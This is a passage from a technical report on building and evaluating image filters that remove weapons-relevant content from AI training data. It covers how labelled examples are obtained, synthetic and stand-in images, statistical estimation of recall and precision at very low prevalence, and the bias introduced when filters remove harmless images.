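Nearly every filter described so far needs labelled examples, if only to set its threshold. A developer can get them for a common category by labelling random images from the corpus, but this would find almost nothing for weapons-relevant procedures. Suppose one image in 100,000 is hazardous. A random sample of 10,000 images then has a 90% chance of containing none, and people would have to look through about 30 million to find 300.

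Pictures of even ordinary laboratory hazards are hard to find. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an extensive web search for real images of hazards such as blocked eyewash stations. The search produced 13 hazardous scenarios and 8 safe ones for comparison.

Specialists who could label hazardous images are also scarce, and a finished collection would be even more sensitive than a list of hashes. Developers can start from a few real examples and search for more, or use substitutes such as generated images. Searching has worked for violent images, but it depends on varied starting examples. Substitutes are cheaper and safer to handle, but a classifier can do very well on them and still fail on a real corpus.

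### How OpenAI found violent images

In 2022, OpenAI published the fullest public account of labelling for a visual training-data filter. The filter was meant to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI wrote a specification for each category and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the images that people label next. It ran the final classifier on the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall, reasoning that a model can be taught more later but can't easily be made to forget.

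*GLIDE* (2021), a paper on an earlier OpenAI generator, describes how the team found its first examples for three categories, including people and violent objects. Images of people are common, so labelling several thousand random images was enough. For violent objects, the team used CLIP to search the dataset for words such as "weapon" and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then labelled images that the classifier was unsure about, and repeated this several times.

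The same search found very few hate symbols, so the team instead trained a classifier on pictures of two symbols from a search engine. Labelling the uncertain images then produced more harmless examples but no additional hate symbols.

A classifier could easily find few images of weapons-relevant procedures, as happened with the hate symbols. The GLIDE team suspected that its data sources had already removed images of hate symbols, which may be right. But a classifier trained on two symbols could also miss many others, and its labels alone can't show whether the corpus is clean or the classifier is missing images.

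### Why labelling flagged images isn't enough

OpenAI's active learning for DALL·E 2 had two parts. In the first, people labelled images that the classifier had flagged. OpenAI set the threshold for nearly 100% recall, so most of the flagged images were false alarms. Adding these to the training set taught the classifier to stop flagging similar images.

As OpenAI points out, labelling the images that a classifier flags and retraining on them doesn't help to find the positives it misses. Suppose that a corpus contains 800 photographs and 200 line drawings that teach bread-making, and that all the labelled examples are photographs. The classifier flags 780 of the photographs, none of the drawings, and 5,000 harmless images, many of them of pottery. People label all 5,780 flagged images, and the developer retrains the classifier.

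The new version raises fewer false alarms about pottery, but its recall probably stays near 78%, because nobody has seen the 200 drawings and the new labels contain no information about them. A lower threshold would help only if the drawings scored higher than most harmless images. The "nearly 100%" figure can also be misleading if a developer measures it on labelled examples, because these include none of the drawings.

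OpenAI used the second part of its method to look for such gaps. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier by cross-validation, each time setting aside some of the labelled images, training on the rest and testing on those set aside. This showed which positive examples the classifier tended to miss. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of those examples, and people labelled the results.

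Suppose the labelled examples include one drawing of how to plait a loaf. Whenever it is held out for testing, the classifier trains only on photographs and misses it. The most similar images in the corpus may include other bread drawings, along with diagrams of how to plait hair. Labelling both kinds teaches the classifier to accept drawings of bread without also accepting diagrams of hair.

The search still needs that first drawing, because it starts from positives that people have already labelled. It also needs embeddings that place similar procedures close together, and standard CLIP embeddings hardly capture the direction of arrows. For weapons-relevant procedures, a developer should therefore vary the first few hundred examples, with drawings, slides, scanned pages and photographs from several fields.

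OpenAI's evidence that the method worked is encouraging but limited. A generator trained on the filtered data generally produced less graphic and explicit content than one trained on the unfiltered data, but OpenAI doesn't publish the classifiers' recall or precision. It does say they removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule. Each round of labelling for a weapons filter would need specialists, whereas most people can recognise violence.

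### A warning from Anthropic's text filter

Anthropic had no labelled documents when it set out to compare text classifiers for CBRN content, so Chen and colleagues generated some. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge.

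The team tried six methods, from a list of hazardous names to large language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model to scan everything. They also tested a version with Sonnet as a second stage.

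Chen and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points, or by 33%. The team found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities.

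Filtering with Sonnet as a second stage slightly raised the score on hazardous questions. The rise may be noise, but a working filter should have clearly lowered the score. Adding the list of hazardous names to the small classifier made no consistent difference.

Chen and colleagues' main explanation is that the real documents differed from the synthetic ones used to compare the classifiers (distribution shift). They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples. The test probably also favoured Sonnet, because versions of the same model had written the synthetic documents. Hazardous content is also much clearer in a direct answer to an exam question than in a few paragraphs of a long report.

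The F1 scores didn't reveal this problem. The team also read samples the filter had flagged and found that they matched the target, but this kind of check reveals false alarms rather than content the filter missed. Only full training runs showed that the second stage didn't help.

### Generated images

Developers can use an image generator to make as many pictures as they want. For *ShieldGemma 2*, Google's team wrote branching lists of topics, settings, regions and art styles, combined entries into prompts, and used its Imagen models to produce about 10,000 images per policy. The language model Gemini 2 Flash then labelled the training images using the policy and a few worked examples, so people had to label very little.

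The team also generated borderline images from prompts that an older text classifier and a much larger model had classified differently. Adding these images raised the F1 for "dangerous content" from 91.3% to 93.7% on Google's own test.

That test also used generated images. For an outside comparison, the team relabelled part of UnsafeBench according to its own policies. The images for "dangerous content" included only a few violations. ShieldGemma 2 caught all of them, while Gemma 3, the general model it was built from, caught 80%. But ShieldGemma 2 also wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless images, compared with 6% for Gemma 3. Training had made the model more sensitive, but its advantage over Gemma 3 was much less clear than on Google's own images.

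Images of technical procedures would be harder to generate than violent scenes. A generated diagram may look convincing but contain steps that make no sense, and a classifier trained on many such diagrams may learn the generator's drawing style instead of the procedure. An accurate diagram would be better for training, but generating it would create new hazardous material.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has measured how well generated images of nuclear equipment prepare a classifier for real ones. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, present Limbo, a public dataset of one million images of uranium containers made with 3D graphics software. They trained classifiers only on generated images and tested them on real photographs:

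| Harmless examples in training | Precision on real photographs | Recall on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty backgrounds | About 28% | About 50% |
| Generated lookalikes, such as propane tanks and beer kegs | About 58% | About 35% |

When the team trained and tested classifiers on generated images of another type of container, precision and recall were both above 85%. The drop on real photographs was therefore large, even though a container is a solid object with a fixed shape. Adding lookalikes doubled precision but made the classifiers miss more real containers.

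In a related paper, *But it Looks so Real!*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall report that early classifiers mistook almost any cylinder for a uranium container, and some models even mistook people for one. In an earlier experiment with remote-controlled arms, changing only the backgrounds of the training images lowered accuracy on real photographs, although the backgrounds were unrelated to the correct answers. Viewers often mistook the generated images for real ones, so developers can't judge training images by how realistic they look. These experiments used small, fairly old image-recognition networks, and newer encoders might do better.

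### Real images with generated text

A developer can also keep real images and generate only the text around them. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for UniFilter, which scores the quality of image-caption pairs and web pages. The team considered generating the images too, but found that leading generators tended to produce particular styles, such as cartoons.

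To get a varied sample, the team sorted web images into 10,000 groups of similar pictures and took four from each. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote captions at four quality levels: unrelated to the image, badly wrong, wrong in one detail, and accurate. The team used a similar method for 40,000 web documents with several images. Generating all 80,000 examples cost several hundred dollars.

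UniFilter was 94.8% accurate on synthetic examples held back from training, and it also worked on real data. A model trained on the image-caption pairs it selected averaged 31.3% on five visual question-answering tests, compared with 28.7% for a model trained on pairs selected by Fang and colleagues' CLIP-based filter. Anthropic's experience shows that a high score on synthetic examples doesn't guarantee good performance on real data.

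UniFilter's method could also teach a classifier about context, though UniFilter itself doesn't detect hazards. A developer could take a real photograph of dough in a bowl and have a language model write a recipe step to go with it, then a shop listing for the bowl. The first pair would be a positive example and the second a negative one.

With such pairs, only the text determines the label, so the classifier could learn to ignore the picture. To prevent this, the team would have to mix in pairs with the same text and different pictures. A real weapons filter would also require generating hazardous text, and the method does not help with diagrams that teach a procedure without any accompanying text.

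### Labels borrowed from other models and datasets

Text filters are more mature than image filters, so a developer can use captions to find candidate images. Google's team did this to add real images to the generated ones in ShieldGemma 2's training data. It ran a text safety classifier on the captions in a large random sample from WebLI, a Google collection of about 10 billion images and captions. It kept images whose captions scored above 0.1 for at least one kind of violation, and picked 120,000 of these at random for training.

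The low threshold lets in many harmless images, which are useful as negative examples. But a hazardous diagram captioned only "Figure 3" would probably never reach the training set. A classifier trained this way learns from the kinds of images that people describe openly, and may do worse on those the text filter misses, where a visual filter would be most useful.

Vision-language models (VLMs) can label images without relying on captions. For SafeVision, Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on unsafe images they had collected by hand, ran it over the LAION-400M dataset, and kept the images that all four VLMs accepted.

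Requiring a unanimous vote produces clean labels but favours easy images. If each model recognises 80% of the true positives and their errors are independent, all four recognise only 41%. In later rounds, SafeVision replaced one of the four models, and its vote counted for more each time. This can remove label noise as the model improves, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes. For technical procedures, all the models might lack the same specialist knowledge, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that a label is correct.

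Human labels can also be wrong for a new purpose. When Google's team relabelled UnsafeBench under Google's policies, it marked as safe many images that the original annotators had marked as unsafe. Tags on photo-sharing sites are another cheap source of labels. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses 500 Flickr photographs with tags such as "rifle" as examples for finding pictures of guns in ImageNet. But such tags usually name the objects in a picture rather than what someone could learn from it.

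### Harmless stand-ins

A developer can build and test much of a filter without any hazardous images. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) is about illegal imagery, so the team had to use a stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. The team also withheld labels that only marked which pictures in a public dataset showed children, because abusers could have used them to check a tool for collecting such pictures.

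Good stand-ins for images of weapons-relevant procedures would share their visual structure, such as numbered steps, arrows, equipment and hands at work. A classifier could learn to recognise images that show how to carry out a step by training on images of electronics repair and routine laboratory methods.

A classifier trained on harmless instructional images, such as those of electronics repair, could not learn which steps are hazardous. Used alone, it would remove ordinary science teaching along with weapons-relevant content, and a threshold chosen for electronics repair might be quite wrong for weapons. It would be more useful as an early stage that picks out instructional images for a stricter check.

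Tests on stand-ins also tend to be too easy. Gastelum and colleagues sensibly chose uranium containers partly because these look distinctive and appear in many public photographs, but hazardous procedures probably have neither property. Success on a stand-in therefore doesn't show that a method will work on the real category, though failure almost certainly means it won't.

### Is there a government collection to start from?

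The closest known collection concerns nuclear technology. *Researchers developing deep learning system to advance nuclear nonproliferation analysis* (Thomas, 2018) describes a system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that places text, images and video in one embedding space. It was meant to let analysts find unlabelled images and videos related to the steps of building a nuclear weapon.

Livermore's specialists collected about 700 images and more than 8,000 video scenes, and labelled them by where they fit in the process of producing nuclear material. The system trained mostly on ordinary images and text, so about a dozen specialist examples per category were enough for good search results. This suggests that a small expert collection could be valuable.

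However, the collection covers only nuclear technology, and there seems to be no public copy. A developer would also have to relabel the images, because the collection was made for analysts looking for signs of a secret programme, who want a photograph of a facility even if nobody could learn a technique from it.

Other real images are even harder to get. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its inspection data confidential, and Limbo shows containers rather than procedures. There seems to be no shared collection of images for chemical or biological weapons. Companies may have private ones, like the biological test images for OpenAI's image monitor.

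### How much expert labelling is needed?

Expert time is scarce, but a developer may not need much of it once a search has narrowed the candidates. If two specialists each review 1,000 images at two minutes per image, the total is about 67 hours. Video takes longer. Livermore's staff needed more than 270 hours to annotate 21 hours of footage, or about 13 hours of work for each hour of video.

Experts also make mistakes. Gastelum, Shead and Rushdi (2021), in *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development*, warn that labelling nuclear images is expensive and prone to error and disagreement, so having two specialists label each image is worth the cost.

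Paying specialists to label images seems justified, because none of the substitutes provides their judgement, which matters most. Stand-ins and generated images can help a developer build the software and train a first version. Specialists should then decide the difficult cases, especially harmless lookalikes and images found by nearest-neighbour search. O'Brien and colleagues likewise used expert-labelled papers to build their text filter.

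The developer doesn't have to hold the hazardous images itself. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether someone has adapted an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material. The researchers never had access to such material, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold it. They also demonstrated the method on legal content. A government laboratory could similarly keep a collection of weapons-relevant images, train or test a developer's classifier on it, and return only the results.

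Returning the trained classifier would carry some risk. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) points out that training on real abuse images may make a detector more accurate, but attackers might then reconstruct some of the images from the published model. The same could apply to weapons-relevant diagrams. A company can keep its classifier private, but a volunteer project that publishes its tools might have to use one trained on stand-ins.

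With so few real examples, developers may also be tempted to reuse the same ones. Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, warn that repeated testing on the same scarce data lets information about the test leak into development, which makes a system look better than it is. Some of the specialists' labels should therefore be set aside until the filter is finished.

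## How can recall and precision be measured when almost nothing is hazardous?

A few hundred expert-labelled images are enough to compare classifiers in development, but not to measure how a filter performs on a corpus where perhaps one image in a million is hazardous. Nearly everything the filter flags will be harmless, and any hazardous images it misses will be among hundreds of millions of harmless ones. The false positive rate is easy to measure and precision takes some effort, but a useful estimate of recall requires either an enormous number of labels or assumptions that are hard to check.

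### Precision falls with prevalence

If π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Take a corpus of one billion images, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The filter flags 900 hazardous images and about 10 million harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.009%. The table shows the same filter at other prevalences:

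| Share of images that are hazardous | Precision |
|---|---|
| 67% | 99.5% |
| 32% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| One in a million | 0.009% |

The top two rows use the highest and lowest shares of violations in Google's test sets for ShieldGemma 2.

To reach even 50% precision, the filter could wrongly flag only about 900 of the billion images. The developer can at least measure the false positive rate without labels, because practically all the images are harmless and the rate is therefore almost exactly the share of the corpus that the filter flags.

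Measuring precision does take labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes this as statistically simple, because people only have to label a random sample of what the filter flagged. This is simple for social media, but here a sample of 10,000 flagged images would contain 0.9 hazardous ones on average. The developer would have to label far more images or first narrow down the 10 million with a stricter filter.

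### Recall depends on images nobody has looked at

Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many hazardous images are among the 990 million the filter passed. Accuracy is not a substitute, because it can be high even when recall is low. Wei and colleagues tried a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

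The obvious approach is to label a random sample of the whole corpus and see what share of the hazardous images in it the filter caught. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels this takes is proportional to

*r*(1 − *r*) / (*w*²π)

where *w* is the precision wanted. If *w* is the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error), the expression gives the number itself. For a recall of 90% and a standard error of 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 100 labels when a third of the images are hazardous, and 36 million when one in a million is.

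### What a clean sample proves

A developer could instead sample only the unflagged images. Suppose that people label *n* of them at random and find nothing hazardous. If a share *p* of the unflagged images were hazardous, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

The chance of a clean sample falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If *p* were larger than 3/*n*, a clean sample would have been unlikely, so 3/*n* is the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

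Suppose the developer has confirmed the 900 hazardous images among the flagged ones, and people then label 3 million unflagged images and find nothing. The upper limit on the share of unflagged images that are hazardous is then one in a million, so the 990 million unflagged images could still include 990 hazardous ones. The developer has shown only that recall is above 900/1,890, or about 48%, although it is really 90%. At five seconds per image, the labelling would take more than 4,000 hours.

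Showing that recall is above 80% would require labeling 13.2 million unflagged images and finding none hazardous. If 100 of all the unflagged images were hazardous, a sample that large would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing none of them.

The clean sample doesn't show that recall is 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples often give the misleading impression of perfect recall. The estimate is also very unstable, because a single hazardous image among the 3 million would represent 330 in the unflagged part of the corpus and lower the estimated recall from 100% to 73%.

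The rule of three also limits what a benchmark can show about false alarms. Google's 500 or so images for "dangerous content" include about 165 harmless ones. A filter that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.8%, or 18 million false flags in a billion images.

### What lawyers learned from sampling the discards

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. In US lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers read a random sample of the documents the search did not select to estimate what share of those documents are relevant, which is called the "elusion".

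A federal court in Illinois ordered an elusion test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018). The law firm Sidley describes another Illinois decision that called elusion testing "a standard quality assurance practice" and gave the typical sample as 1,000 to 2,400 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents, close to the top of that range, is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

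A margin of error of 2 percentage points is reasonable if a tenth of the discarded documents might be relevant. It would be useless for the image corpus, where 2% of the unflagged images is about 20 million. Even if a sample of 2,400 unflagged images contained no hazardous ones, the classifier could still have missed 1.2 million.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, argue that such samples are also too small for lawsuits. The stated margin applies to elusion, and the margin for recall is several times larger. They say a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. They also object to letting reviewers know how the software or a colleague classified a document, because reviewers then tend to agree with that classification.

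A later comparison suggests that the errors can be large. According to ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, Grossman and four colleagues studied a review of 169,000 documents. They estimated recall from an elusion sample alone and from a stratified sample, which draws from several parts of the collection. In one case the elusion estimate was 94% and the stratified estimate 65%, and in another they were 91% and 55%. In three other cases the elusion estimate was 16 to 25 percentage points higher. An elusion sample includes only discarded documents, so it can't reveal mistakes among those already counted as relevant.

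### Sampling by score

People can find more of the missed images if they look where these are likelier to be. In stratified sampling by score, the developer divides the unflagged images into groups (strata) according to a classifier's score, and people label a random sample from each. If group *h* has *Nₕ* images, and people find *xₕ* hazardous ones among *nₕ* labels, the estimated number of misses is

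*N*₁*x*₁/*n*₁ + *N*₂*x*₂/*n*₂ + …

Scaling up each group separately corrects for the uneven sampling. A poor classifier doesn't bias the estimate, but the method reduces the number of labels needed only if hazardous images tend to score higher.

In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend using groups of equal size and labelling a small pilot sample from each to find where more labels would help most. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 items from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

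These tests involved categories that are much more common than hazardous images. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses in the billion-image corpus score just below the threshold:

| Unflagged images | Number | Hazardous | Labels | Hazardous images in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 80 | 100,000 | 8 |
| All others | 989 million | 20 | 100,000 | 0.002 |

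People would typically find about eight hazardous images in the first group and none in the second. The developer would estimate 80 misses and a recall of 92%, which is close to the truth. A random sample of 200,000 unflagged images would almost certainly have contained no hazardous images.

But the 100,000 clean labels in the second group are still consistent with nearly 30,000 misses in it, so the developer could guarantee only that recall is above about 3%. The estimate is good because the score placed most of the hazardous images near the threshold, which the developer can't confirm from the labels. If the classifier had never learned to recognise line drawings, the second group could contain hundreds of hazardous ones without affecting the result.

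### How platforms estimate prevalence

Video and social media platforms use similar methods to estimate how often people see forbidden content. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, explains that YouTube divides views into five groups, four by classifier score and one for videos without a score. People check a random sample from each group, totaling thousands of views a day, and YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily using the previous 90 days' results. From early 2020 to early 2021, the estimated share of views that broke the rules was between 0.17% and 0.20% each quarter, with a margin of error of 0.010 to 0.015 percentage points.

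Barnett tested the design on an invented population with a true rate of 0.20%. With 4,000 labels, the standard error for one day was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for simple random sampling. Using nine groups instead of five reduced the standard error only to 0.052. More than half of the labels still went to the lowest-risk group, because it contained 80% of the views and a fifth of the violations.

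Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates the rate of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and the rate of nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08%. Such figures depend on the measurement method as well as the content. In 2025, the reported rate of nudity on Instagram rose because Meta had improved its measurement, while actual views of such content did not increase, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

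The platforms' experience shows that large, continuous samples are practical, but hazardous images may be much rarer than the content platforms measure. At a prevalence of one in a million, a random sample of 4,000 images a day would contain one hazardous image roughly every eight months. Platforms also count views, which gives popular videos more weight. The developer of a training corpus would instead count each item equally, regardless of how often it had been viewed.

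### Giving every image its own chance of selection

Importance sampling works without groups. The developer gives each image *i* a probability *qᵢ* of selection at each draw, with higher probabilities for higher scores. If *yᵢ* is 1 for a hazardous image and 0 for a harmless one, *n* draws from the unflagged images give the estimate

misses = (1/*n*) × (sum of *yᵢ*/*qᵢ* over the images drawn)

Dividing by *qᵢ* corrects for the uneven selection. Every hazardous image must have a known probability of being selected that is above zero. This includes images without a score, which could otherwise never enter the sample.

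Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year. The company selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated a population in which about 0.5% of items were violations. When they used the score to set the sampling probabilities, 1.9% of the sampled items were violations, and the confidence interval was 46% narrower than without the score. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. The few sampled items with tiny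 probabilities had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

A hazard filter could easily run into this problem. Suppose a classifier scores a hazardous drawing so low that the drawing has a one in 10,000 chance of entering the sample. Nearly every sample will miss it, so the estimate will usually be too low. When a sample does include it, the drawing counts as 10,000 images.

An adaptive version of importance sampling updates the sampling probabilities as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein found that random and stratified sampling had squared errors at least ten times as large as the importance-sampling methods did on a task with about 1,000 negative items for every positive one. But the rarest category in their tests was about 300 times more common than a one-in-a-million category. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which also uses importance sampling, notes that very few methods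 are designed for rare categories and very small labelling budgets.

Dividing items into groups before sampling them with unequal probabilities (importance sampling) gives some protection if the scores that guide the sampling are poor. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) measured efficiency relative to random sampling, where 1 means no gain. On a breast cancer dataset, efficiency was 0.92 for importance sampling alone and 1.65 when it was combined with grouping. On handwritten digits, however, importance sampling alone did better, with 3.44 against 2.20 for the combination.

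With either method, the sampling score should come from a different model than the filter, or from several models. Otherwise, human reviewers are least likely to see the hazardous images that the filter misses.

### Using one filter to check another

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. Two filters can serve as the two catches. If filter A finds *a* hazardous images, filter B finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same images, the estimates are

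total hazardous images = *ab*/*m*

recall of A = *m*/*b*

Suppose A is the image filter from the example and B is a text filter that reads only captions. Specialists check everything B flagged and confirm 200 hazardous images, of which A had flagged 180. That suggests A has a recall of 90% and, since A found 900 hazardous images, that there are 1,000 in total. Estimating A's recall requires checking only the images B flagged, so B can be a narrow filter that finds few hazardous images but raises few false alarms.

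This capture-recapture method assumes that the filters' detections are independent, meaning that A is no more likely to catch a hazardous image that B caught than one that B missed. But images that are easy for one filter to detect are often easy for the other. Suppose that half of the 1,000 hazardous images are clearly labelled diagrams and half are photographs without labels, and that each filter catches 90% of the diagrams and 10% of the photographs. Each filter catches 500 images, about 410 of which the other also catches. The method then estimates that there are 610 hazardous images and that each filter's recall is 82%, when the true recall is 50%. Using one filter that analyses pixels and another that analyses captions should reduce this error, but both may miss an unlabelled photograph with an uninformative caption.

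*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related method to estimate how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find. The method worked well in simulations. There seems to be no published test of the two-filter version on hazardous images.

Comparing two filters is easier than measuring the recall of either one. If specialists confirm 900 hazardous images from one filter and 600 from another on the same corpus, the first has 1.5 times the recall of the second, however many hazardous images the corpus contains. Grossman and Cormack point out that researchers devised recall for comparisons like this, not to certify a single search.

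### Planting test images

A developer can also avoid the search for rare images by hiding some known hazardous ones in the corpus and counting how many the filter flags. If *k* of *K* planted images get flagged, the estimated recall is *k*/*K*, with a standard error of

√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*K*)

If a classifier flags 90 of 100 planted images, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%. That interval doesn't depend on the size of the corpus or on how common hazardous images are in it, so 100 planted images give a far narrower range than labels on 3 million clean images.

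However, the interval covers only sampling error. The method assumes that the planted images resemble the hazardous images already in the corpus, and nobody knows what all of those look like. In the earlier bread-making example, the filter caught 780 of 800 photographs but none of 200 line drawings. Planting only photographs would suggest a recall of about 98%, when the true figure is 78%. Planting images from the same collection as the training examples would overstate recall in the same way.

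A developer could reduce this bias by planting several types of image, such as drawings, slides, scanned pages and photographs, and reporting recall for each. The images should go through the same resizing and compression as the rest of the corpus and have realistic captions or surrounding pages. The developer then has to remove all the planted images before training, including those the filter missed.

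### Mistaken labels can outnumber real hazards

The sampling methods so far assume that the labels are right. If people correctly identify a share *s* of hazardous images and wrongly mark a share *e* of harmless ones as hazardous, the share they report is

measured share = *s* × true share + *e* × (1 − true share)

Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items break the rules and the error rate *e* is also 0.1%, about half of all reported violations are false. The problem is far worse in the example, where only one in 9.9 million unflagged images is hazardous. At the same error rate, a sample of 3 million unflagged images would produce about 3,000 false reports and, on average, 0.3 true ones. A developer who treated every report as correct would estimate 990,000 misses and a recall of 0.09%.

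In principle, rearranging the formula corrects for the errors:

true share = (measured share − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

In practice, the correction subtracts two almost equal numbers. If the developer estimates *e* at 0.099% when it is 0.1%, the corrected count still includes about 9,900 misses that never happened. Measuring *e* more exactly would require a very large number of harmless images with verified labels.

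It is better to have specialists recheck every image reported as hazardous. At two minutes each, 3,000 images would take 100 hours. The specialists shouldn't know what the filter or the first reviewer decided, and several opinions are better than one. In two policy areas at Pinterest, the F1 for a majority vote of three reviewers was about 3 percentage points higher than for a single reviewer.

Rechecking can't recover hazardous images that the first reviewers labeled harmless. If reviewers miss 20% of the hazardous images they see, the lower bound on recall from 3 million harmless labels falls from 48% to 42%.

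Experts also disagree with each other. According to Grossman and Cormack, an expert who reviewed an entire document collection would have a recall of only about 65% when measured against a second expert's judgements. A filter for weapons-relevant procedures might therefore have a low measured recall partly because specialists disagree about which procedures are weapons-relevant.

Language models could make very large samples affordable. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day for about 95% less than human review costs, so it could label 3 million in three days. But Wei and colleagues insist on human labels, because a classifier's errors bias the estimate. The model doing the labelling may also miss the same hazardous items as the filter.

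## What useful images do coarse filters remove?

Hazardous images are so rare that almost everything a weapons filter removes will be harmless. Filters tend to make mistakes on images that resemble their target, so a few subjects lose far more images than others. The developer would hardly notice the same loss if it were spread evenly over the corpus. Nobody seems to have measured this unevenness for a weapons filter, so the best evidence comes from filters for sexual and violent images, and from one that selects for quality.

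### What OpenAI's filters removed

The filters for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of its training images, most of them harmless. OpenAI compared image generators trained with and without the filters and found that filtering had increased a bias toward men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%, even though they judged only the images. OpenAI suggests that the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

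The count took only a few minutes. A developer could run the same check on a weapons filter with words like "microscope" or "fertiliser".

### How the reweighting works

OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves twice as many cat photographs as dog photographs, so giving each dog photograph twice the weight in training restores the balance.

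A real dataset has too many subjects to adjust by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a small classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, to guess which dataset each image came from. Each image's weight is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered dataset and a third of the filtered one. An ideal classifier would give a dog photograph a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset, so the photograph's weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat photograph gets a weight of 0.75.

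OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would learn which broad categories had shrunk instead of the filter's exact rule. The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting can't help if a filter removes every diagram of a technique. If only a few survive, giving them large weights has the same effect as repeating them many times, and OpenAI found that its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-copies in the dataset. Any hazardous diagrams that a weapons filter missed probably look like the harmless ones it removed, so reweighting would make the model learn more from the hazardous ones too.

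### The DataComp audit

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited DataComp's standard CLIP filter, which selects for quality instead of safety. It keeps the 30% of image-text pairs whose image and caption match best. The team ran it on 12.8 million pairs and compared pass rates for different kinds of pair.

Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Among pictures of a single face, software classified 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Older women and younger men were among the groups with low pass rates. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language, and content from non-Western websites generally passed less often than content from Western ones.

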